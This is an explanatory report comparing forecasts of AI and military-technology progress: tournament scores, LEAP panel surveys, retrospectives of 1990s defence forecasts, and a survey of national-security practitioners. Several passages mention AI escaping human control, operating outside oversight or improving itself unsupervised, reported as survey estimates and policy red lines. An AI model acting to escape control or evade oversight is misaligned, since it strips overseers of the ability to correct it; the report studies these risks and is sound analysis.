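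In both cases the opponents had measured slightly different things, and could discover this within a reasonable time by collecting or reanalysing data. FRI's participants cleared up some misunderstandings about wording, but a large disagreement remained that no dataset could settle.

Even a good test doesn't guarantee that anyone will concede. A large collaboration published in *Nature* in 2025 tested two theories of consciousness, using predictions that supporters of each had agreed on in advance. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but leading supporters of each continued to defend them. Predictions from such theories also depend on assumptions about brains and measurements, so supporters can give up one of those assumptions instead of the theory. Participants in the dispute over the pace of military AI could do the same if, say, a new targeting system failed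 to change the course of a war.

The closest case to the pace dispute is a joint statement by two teams with opposite views of AI's future, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Three members of the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario wrote it with the two computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. That essay, published in the same month as the scenario, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did.

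The teams had already argued at length. Members of the two teams had debated each other in pairs, and AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had disputed six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that people can keep AI safe by controlling it without solving alignment. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two positions, and to understand one worldview while committed to another.

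The two teams instead found measures that both could support. According to an AI-generated abstract of the statement, these included that governments should build the capacity to track AI development, that developers should be open about their systems and accept independent audits, and that nobody should let AI control critical systems by itself or improve itself without oversight. The teams also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that spreading AI's benefits through the economy is good. The abstract adds a joint forecast that AI will keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. That is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, so the abstract may have presented a possibility as a prediction.

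The teams could agree on these measures without accepting each other's forecasts. Someone who expects superintelligence within years wants audits to catch a dangerous system before it escapes control, while someone who expects gradual change may want them for the same reasons that societies inspect aircraft and medicines. Kapoor and colleagues also chose their own subjects, so they could write about what they agreed on and leave out the rest. FRI, by contrast, had asked its participants to concentrate on the probability that divided them most.

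FRI's groups may have had similar common ground without recording it. Several sceptics objected to being called sceptics, saying that they too were worried about AI and that a 1% chance of extinction was high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. FRI asked participants whether governments would adopt various AI policies and how that would change the risk, but it never asked the two groups to write down which policies they would both support.

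## How the forecasts scored once events were known

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. In September 2025, FRI published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which compares the outcomes with participants' 2022 forecasts. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI counts 172 questions in the tournament, rather than the 59 usually quoted, presumably because it counts each date and part of a question separately. The scores therefore cover less than a quarter of those 172 questions and none of the long-run ones.

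### Equal scores for superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. According to FRI, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public, whose forecasts FRI used for comparison, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly at the third percentile.

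FRI also compared participants with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. FRI found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

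A no-change rule does well only while nothing surprising happens. Suppose 20 questions each ask about a rare event, and a careful forecaster gives each event a 5% chance while the rule gives it 0%. If none of the events happens, the rule has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster has 0.0025. If one happens, the rule's average rises to 0.05 and the forecaster's to 0.0475, which puts the forecaster slightly ahead. Defence analysts and AI-risk researchers disagree about whether a large surprise is coming, and good scores from uneventful years can't resolve that disagreement.

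### AI came faster than expected, green technology slower

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved, according to FRI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

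| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament ended.

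A low percentage on one question is weak evidence that the forecaster is bad. If each percentage is the chance of a result at least as good as the one achieved, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions, averaging 50%. For four unrelated questions, the chance of an average of *m* or lower is (4*m*)⁴/24 when *m* is at most 25%. This formula gives about 0.1% for the superforecasters' average and 4% for the experts'.

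The four questions were related, however. Language models improved at mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time, so anyone who did not foresee that advance was likely to do badly on all four. It is safer to treat the result as one large surprise than as four separate failures. The timing was also unlucky. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

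Participants may have gone wrong partly by underestimating investment. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their expectations with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. The superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending on training would grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts' by 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Because Epoch's figures were also estimates, the comparison does not test the forecasts against known outcomes.

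By contrast, the same participants overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

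The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters did on both AI and these two climate questions, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two groups' similar overall accuracy may therefore depend partly on which questions happened to resolve. A tournament with more AI questions and fewer about energy could have put the experts ahead, even if everyone's forecasting skill were the same.

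### Why a good score does not identify the right long-run forecast

The XPT was meant to offer a way forward when persuasion failed. If people who forecast the next few years accurately hold distinctive views about the next century, a government could adopt those views without waiting for everyone to agree. To test whether they do, FRI divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

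The AI experts did better on the AI questions, but that is little reason to favour their higher estimates of the danger. A person can foresee that models will pass mathematics tests and still think they will never kill anyone. The strongest proponents of AI risk also made near-term forecasts similar to other participants', so scores on those questions can hardly separate the two groups.

Short-run skill may still be related to long-run estimates, despite the lack of correlation in the scores. A score over a few dozen questions depends heavily on luck, which weakens any correlation with other beliefs. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-run estimates would appear as only about 0.15, because it would be multiplied by the square root of the remaining quarter, which is one half. With 169 participants, many of whom skipped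 questions, FRI could easily miss an effect that small.

Accuracy on one set of questions carries over to others of the same kind. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* compares ways of predicting who will do well in a forecasting competition, and finds that psychological traits are useful early on but past performance becomes the better predictor as results accumulate. Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Both ranges are shorter than a year.

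More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, which will show whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold particular views about the long run. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. FRI reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a trivial difference. If he has, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, which are bad for both groups but somewhat better for the experts. Even a question that bears directly on the dispute may therefore do little to show whom to trust unless the less likely outcome occurs.

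### Newer forecasts from LEAP

Participants in the XPT made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released. LEAP, which began in 2025, gives a more recent test, and its panelists have again tended to underestimate scores on AI benchmarks. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026. The median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%, a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

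A reader of that post pointed out that the result depended on only 15 hard problems. At the time of the survey, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was worth 6.7 percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two correct answers. The forecast was clearly too low, but a jump from three problems that some model could solve to five is less dramatic than the percentages make it look.

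LEAP has also asked about the task-length measure published by METR, the organisation whose tests supplied the best crux in the 2023 study. METR measures a software task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and estimates the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete 80% of the time was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

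Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December would mean doubling about every seven months, but the measure doubled in less than three weeks. Some of that speed comes from METR measuring models one at a time, which makes the figure jump whenever it adds a strong one. The question stays open until the end of 2026. The final figure can't be lower than 3.1 hours, so the public's median is already slightly too low. The experts and superforecasters will have underestimated progress only if METR publishes a result above about 3.5 hours.

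Superforecasters gave slightly higher forecasts than experts here, and they also expected models to manage eight-hour tasks sooner. The XPT's pattern, in which superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than experts, therefore doesn't hold for every question. The two groups largely agree on this measure, though they may still disagree about how such models will affect the world.

### How military forecasters did over twenty years

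Defence analysts also disagreed about the pace of change in the 1990s. Early that decade, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, concluded that the world was probably entering a "revolution in military affairs" driven by information technology. Department leaders soon accepted this, according to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* in Issues in Science and Technology. As in the current dispute, funding depended on the answer. Supporters of the idea wanted to spend more on preparing for an uncertain future and less on overseas engagement and near-term threats, according to Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia*.

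Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, was one of the sceptics. Supporters of the revolution often cited Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, and argued that other military technologies were starting to improve at a similar pace. O'Hanlon tested this claim in a 2000 book by forecasting how far 29 technologies would advance by 2020. He drew on basic physics, the engineering literature and interviews at weapons laboratories. He rated the expected progress as moderate if it was an improvement of up to a few tens of percent, high if it was perhaps 50% to 100%, and revolutionary if it would let forces do important things they previously could not attempt.

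O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, graded his own forecasts.

| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Confirmed in 2018 | Revised down | Revised up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 0 | 2 |

O'Hanlon was right about 19 of the 29 technologies, by his own assessment, and concluded that history had generally supported his caution. But none of the eight technologies he expected to make high progress did so, as the middle row of the table shows. Chemical and biological sensors, for example, remained slow and unwieldy, and most could detect only one agent at a time. Someone who had answered "moderate" for everything would have been right 24 times out of 29. As in the XPT, a crude assumption of little change outscored a careful individual. But that assumption would have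 missed computer hardware, computer software and robotics, the three technologies he ended up calling revolutionary, which are the ones a defence planner most needs to know about.

O'Hanlon thought he had erred most over robotics and cybersecurity. He had looked at technologies one at a time, so he underestimated how much drones would improve when smaller and cheaper computers were combined with other advances. He had also not foreseen the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which gave the armed forces urgent reasons to use drones. In cybersecurity, he had expected computers to get much better but had not foreseen the weaknesses they would create. American forces built those weaknesses into their own systems, and he wrote that this may have been the most consequential development of the period.

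A single analyst gave these grades to his own forecasts two years before the deadline, using categories he called subjective. They are still unusually candid, and his explanations of the errors are more useful than the total. Several of his cautious forecasts rested on physics. He doubted that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, because electromagnetic radiation penetrates at most 100 to 200 metres of water and sonar was already mature. In 2018 he judged that anti-submarine warfare was still mostly very hard. The faster research on undersea sensing in OpenAI's thought experiment would have to overcome the same physical limits.

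### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

A larger study gives a more favourable picture of military forecasting. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists independently scored how far each forecast had come true, from 0 to 1. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, called the overall accuracy "quite high".

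A forecast counted as entirely true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020 as a complete system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. How widely armed forces had adopted the technology was deliberately left out of the scoring, on the grounds that they often don't field new weapons until there is a war, and that forecasts of technology should be separate from forecasts of politics.

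This rule is generous. It gives full credit for a technology that arrived ten years early. It also covers only what the forecasters named, so missing an important development doesn't lower their score. Kott and Perconti excluded statements too vague to judge and turned cautious ones ("it is possible, if research succeeds") into flat predictions, so their results can't show whether the forecasters were as confident as they should have been. The study also isn't fully independent of O'Hanlon's review, because his book was the largest single source and contributed to 33 of the forecasts.

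Stricter rules produce much lower scores. Kott and Perconti cite work by Fye and colleagues, who counted a technology forecast as successful only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event came between 2014 and 2026. By this standard, 38% to 39% of forecasts covering up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those covering 11 years or more.

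The Olympiad forecasts show how much the scoring rule matters. In 2022 the median expert predicted that an AI would win gold in 2030, eight years ahead, so Fye's margin would be 2.4 years. The median superforecaster predicted 2035, 13 years ahead, for a margin of 3.9 years. An AI won gold in July 2025, earlier than either margin allows, so both forecasts fail. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the statements "an AI will win gold by 2030" and "an AI will win gold by 2035" would both be entirely true. The contrast between "quite high" accuracy for military technology and poor accuracy for AI is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better until someone scores both the same way.

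Adoption is an even stricter standard for scoring forecasts. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs. Only four had passed $10 billion in sales 10 to 15 years later, though many of the others may have worked well in a laboratory.

Accuracy also varies by subject. Kott and Perconti found a strongly significant difference in accuracy between forecasts about gathering and processing information and forecasts about physical effects. They also cite a review of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. Less than half proved correct in every field except computers and communications, the area closest to AI, where about 80% did. The XPT's participants did badly in that area, but they were estimating the exact level of a fast-moving score, which is harder than predicting that something will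 exist within 33 years.

### The record of intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts have a comparatively good record, but it concerns a different skill, because they mostly forecast events such as elections, coups and missile tests. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence official Alan Barnes scored about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their main fault was hedging too much. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that *Technology Review*'s forecasts were much less accurate than the strategic intelligence forecasts that researchers had scored, and suggests that accountability may explain the difference. Analysts have to answer for their predictions, while magazines seldom check their old ones.

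By 2010, IARPA had also set up classified prediction markets, in which US intelligence employees with access to secret information traded contracts that paid out if a given event happened, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. The Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's later public tournament, relied on volunteers without such access. Its members recall in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that they also had no statistical models for most questions.

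Superforecasters are often said to have been about 30% more accurate than the analysts in the classified market. Some of that advantage may have come from how the forecasts were combined. The market combined the analysts' views into a price, whereas the Good Judgment Project gave its best forecasters extra weight and adjusted the average statistically. The results show that secret information does not guarantee a large advantage in accuracy, but they are not enough to conclude that generalists can replace analysts who have it.

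Analysts' working methods don't guarantee accuracy either. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argued that the profession's standards of good practice came from the insights of prominent insiders and that the agencies had never systematically tested them. They suggested that some of these practices could be making analysis worse. So although defence analysts bring knowledge of armed forces to a tournament on military AI, they can't assume that their professional training will produce good probabilities.

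### Capability, fielding and military AI

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI models would do on tests. The evidence does not show that military forecasters made a similar error about fielding, which would have let each side of the pace dispute correct the other. On two climate questions, forecasters overestimated green technology, where progress depends on factories, equipment and investment. That fits the slow view's claim that laboratory results spread slowly through the physical world, but two climate questions are weak evidence for a claim about armies.

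The military studies contain little evidence about fielding. Kott and Perconti deliberately left it out. O'Hanlon considered which technologies forces could deploy, but most of his errors were about the technology itself, as with the sensors that never became fast enough. He also misjudged the fielding of drones, which went faster than he had expected. Steckler allowed for fast adoption only in a total war between great powers, but in O'Hanlon's account a much smaller threat was enough to speed up drone adoption, at least by a force that was already fighting and could see lives being saved.

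O'Hanlon made a different kind of mistake about cybersecurity. He was right that computers would improve enormously, and the armed forces adopted them, but he was wrong about the consequences because the new systems gave opponents new ways to attack. Two people who agreed on what an AI system could do and when it would be fielded could likewise overestimate or underestimate its effects. Forecasts of these effects are also the hardest to score, since O'Hanlon added that nobody could measure the damage to American power without a war between near-equals.

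No scored record seems to cover military AI itself. The closest is a handful of Kott and Perconti's forecasts, including armed drone swarms that destroy ground targets, robotic scout vehicles, and unmanned tanks or guns. Seven of nine assessors judged the scout forecast entirely true, and six of eight said the same of the tank or gun forecast. But a vehicle could satisfy either forecast even if a soldier drove it remotely and made every decision. The forecasts also carry no probabilities, and the assessors judged whether such systems existed, not whether any army depended on them.

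AI-risk researchers also lack a comparable record. The AI Futures Project regularly revises its estimates of when AI will take over coding from human engineers, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier. Publishing revisions lets readers see how the forecasts change with new evidence, but nobody can score them until the event happens. O'Hanlon, a cautious sceptic, has likewise published forecasts of military technology for 2020 to 2040. He wrote in 2018 that AI could help make those decades somewhat more revolutionary than the previous two, which concedes something to the fast view but is too vague to score.

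## Surveys: how far apart national-security practitioners and AI experts are

The best-known arguments about the pace of military AI come from people who write about the subject for a living, and their colleagues may hold different or weaker opinions. If most defence analysts and AI experts expect AI to advance at about the same pace, a tournament between the two groups would address a dispute that few participants have. Surveys can show whether the groups disagree, provided both answer the same questions.

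### Who answered the practitioners' survey

Few surveys have reached the defence side. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of FRI, who said this group had been very difficult for FRI to reach. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Two of its four authors work at IST and two, including Williams, at FRI. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

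IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to anyone who finished the survey. Of the 111 who did, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of those had served in the Department of Defense. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries.

They were also unusually interested in AI. Technology or technology policy was a main area of expertise for 55%, compared with 35% for defence, command and weapons. Some 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is important. The survey had more than 70 questions and took up to 50 minutes, so a force planner who considers AI overrated had little reason to complete it.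 It is therefore a better guide to the views of officials who already deal with AI than to those of defence analysts in general.

Most questions asked people to choose, rank or rate fixed options, which everyone saw in the same order. This may have favoured the options near the top. Sixteen people were interviewed and may have felt some pressure to give respectable answers. For questions about timelines, respondents gave the dates by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90% date earlier than their 50% date, and the researchers kept only the 50% date. So about one in seven of these experienced officials had trouble expressing uncertainty the way forecasters do.

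### Timelines and loss of control

The survey defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% of best guesses were 2035 or earlier. The median for an ASI-like system, defined as one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, was 2038, though 20 people said it would never come. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's web summary of the survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040.

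Respondents agreed much less about losing control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. IST's web page and a press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, both wrongly state that 33% of respondents expected the scenario, when 33% was the median probability. Mauro also quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years, although at least half of them had put the chance at 33% or lower.

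A majority of respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who gives loss of control a 33% chance and extinction less than 1% must think that people would survive nearly every loss of control, or must have counted milder cases, such as one system escaping its operators for a while. The web page describes the scenario as one with "no way to regain" control, which should exclude the milder cases, but respondents may not have read it so strictly.

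### Risk above the acceptable level

IST's most quoted finding is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This figure combines answers to two questions. IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% of respondents said at least 10%. It also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. In response, 35% chose a limit below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

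Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Both offered ranges instead of exact numbers, so the researchers compared the ranges.

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% combines the first two rows, about 34 people, which is under a third of the sample. The nine people in the middle row may not object to the risk, since someone who estimates it at 1% and would accept 4% could have chosen the same range for both. Without them, the share falls to 45%, so it is wrong to claim, as in one of the survey's chart headings, that most experts put the risk above their own limit. The result is still remarkable because about 25 people with national-security experience think their society is running a larger risk of mass death than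 it should accept.

### Military use and red lines

Many respondents sounded doubtful that the armed forces could absorb AI quickly. Only 2% saw no significant military opportunities in it, and the most popular opportunities were cyber defence (73%) and intelligence analysis (61%). But the obstacles they named were a shortage of trained people, data locked in incompatible systems, slow procurement and a fear of failed programmes. One respondent thought leaders overestimated what AI could do in the near term and underestimated how hard it was to build into military equipment.

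Many respondents also thought that the national-security establishment was underestimating the speed of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. The survey suggests that officials who work on AI commonly believe both that it will match humans by 2032 and that the Pentagon will be slow to use it, and these beliefs are compatible. Their greatest military concern, which 62% ranked in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations beyond commanders' ability to control them. This could happen only if forces adopt AI, perhaps faster than they should.

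None of the reported results gives a date or a probability for AI changing the balance between great powers. The closest question was about how AI would reshape conflict. The largest group (32%) was unsure, while 23% expected new great-power conflict, 19% more frequent regional wars and 15% no significant change. A majority (54%) thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, but this is weak evidence about who would win a war.

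Respondents agreed most about what AI should not be allowed to do.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems by itself | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI may not conduct cyber operations by itself | 67% |
| AI may not kill without human authorisation | 56% |
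| AI may not be used for mass surveillance | 52% |

Supporters of the nuclear rules give up little, because US policy already leaves launch decisions to humans. Support falls to 56% for a rule on lethal weapons, which would restrict systems that armed forces want to field. Even so, people whose estimates of the chance of losing control ranged from 15% to more than 75% largely agreed on the nuclear limits, much as the *AI 2027* team and its critics could agree on audits.

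### LEAP's panel and its distant questions

The closest counterpart on the AI side is LEAP, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as a three-year project to map what experts, superforecasters and the public expect of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding paper from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes monthly surveys, but FRI ran nine waves between June 2025 and June 2026.

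The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than a third of LEAP's "AI experts" work on policy, like many of IST's respondents, and fewer than a quarter are computer scientists. FRI did not choose the experts for their views on AI risk, so they can't be treated as a sample of AI-risk researchers.

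LEAP handles long-range questions in two main ways. It asks panelists to assume that AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid, as described in written scenarios, and to forecast what follows. For events that are hard to define, it asks them to forecast what panelists will say in the future, and uses those later answers to judge the outcome.

The second method led to a mistake in FRI's first LEAP report. FRI had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Readers objected, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who discussed the error with FRI. FRI corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP* to give the expected share of panelists instead. Titotal then published a full explanation of the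 error.

The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" can differ widely from the chance that a majority will choose it. Suppose one expert is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but the first thinks a majority is impossible and the second gives it a 23% chance. An expert who answers 23% could put the chance of a majority as high as about 46%, by assuming that either just over half the panel will choose "rapid" or nobody will. Because the same answer fits any chance from 0% to about 46%, it is of little use to a defence planner who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

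In its later question on AGI, FRI avoids this confusion by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. But a project planned for three years may have no panel left to ask in 2050, and a panel with different members might give a different answer.

### When LEAP's panel expects AGI

For this question, asked in April and May 2026, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

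These dates sound earlier than they are, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2065, on the assumption that it comes before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% about halfway between, around 2057. This is only approximate because it treats the group's medians as if they came from one person.

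### Whether the XPT's gap persists

In 2022 the XPT's superforecasters were much more sceptical about AI than its experts were. That difference has mostly disappeared in LEAP's forecasts of AI's capabilities and general importance. Superforecasters now expect AGI three years earlier than experts do. They also expect models to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030.

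LEAP also asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more.

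The widest gap in the XPT, however, was over catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026 and defined catastrophe almost as the XPT did, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It gives the experts' medians under two of the scenarios but none for the superforecasters. The table shows these expert medians beside the XPT's medians for AI catastrophe.

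| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For 2100, the forecasts of LEAP's experts are close to those of the XPT's superforecasters if progress is slow and close to those of its AI experts if progress is rapid. Their overall forecast probably lies in between, but calculating it requires the probability of each scenario, which LEAP's original question failed to measure. The pattern suggests that some of the XPT's disagreement was about how capable AI would become, as McCluskey guessed. It is weaker evidence that experts have become less worried, because the XPT's experts included many people from the effective altruism movement and LEAP recruited more widely.

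The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance, and the experts 62%, that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. But a disaster that kills 50 people is so much smaller than one that kills 10% of humanity that agreement about the first is weak evidence about the second.

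The XPT's gap has therefore mostly closed on capability, but evidence on catastrophe is lacking. These results come from FRI's short summaries, which can lose detail. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that an earlier summary made superforecasters sound too confident that AI would soon beat them at forecasting, and that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in that question, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

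### Where the two surveys can be compared

The surveys suggest that national-security practitioners expect AGI sooner than AI experts do, contrary to the usual picture of the pace dispute. IST's median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040, while LEAP's median expert gave it about a 20% chance by 2039. The surveys overlapped in time, so news about AI can explain little of the difference.

Different definitions explain some of the gap. LEAP's AGI must outperform most professionals at an affordable cost and convince a majority of the panel, whereas IST's only has to reach human level. But IST's respondents also gave a median date of 2038 for a system that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, which would presumably outperform 90% of professionals too. That is about two decades before LEAP's overall date. IST's median may be somewhat too early if it excludes the 20 people who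 answered "never", and the question didn't include LEAP's conditions on cost and agreement. Still, definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

Selection may explain much of the rest. *Welcome to 2036*, from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries, carried out in November and December 2025. Unlike IST's survey, it asked about world affairs in general. According to IFLScience's *450 Experts Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036*, 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036. In IST's survey, 80% gave a best guess of 2035 or earlier. Newer models may have led some people to bring their dates forward between the two surveys, but strategists who don't specialise in AI probably also expect slower progress.

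AI researchers' forecasts vary too. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences forecast human-level AI by 2047. The survey is out of date, but its forecast is closer to LEAP's than to IST's. AI specialists at the AI Futures Project have much shorter timelines.

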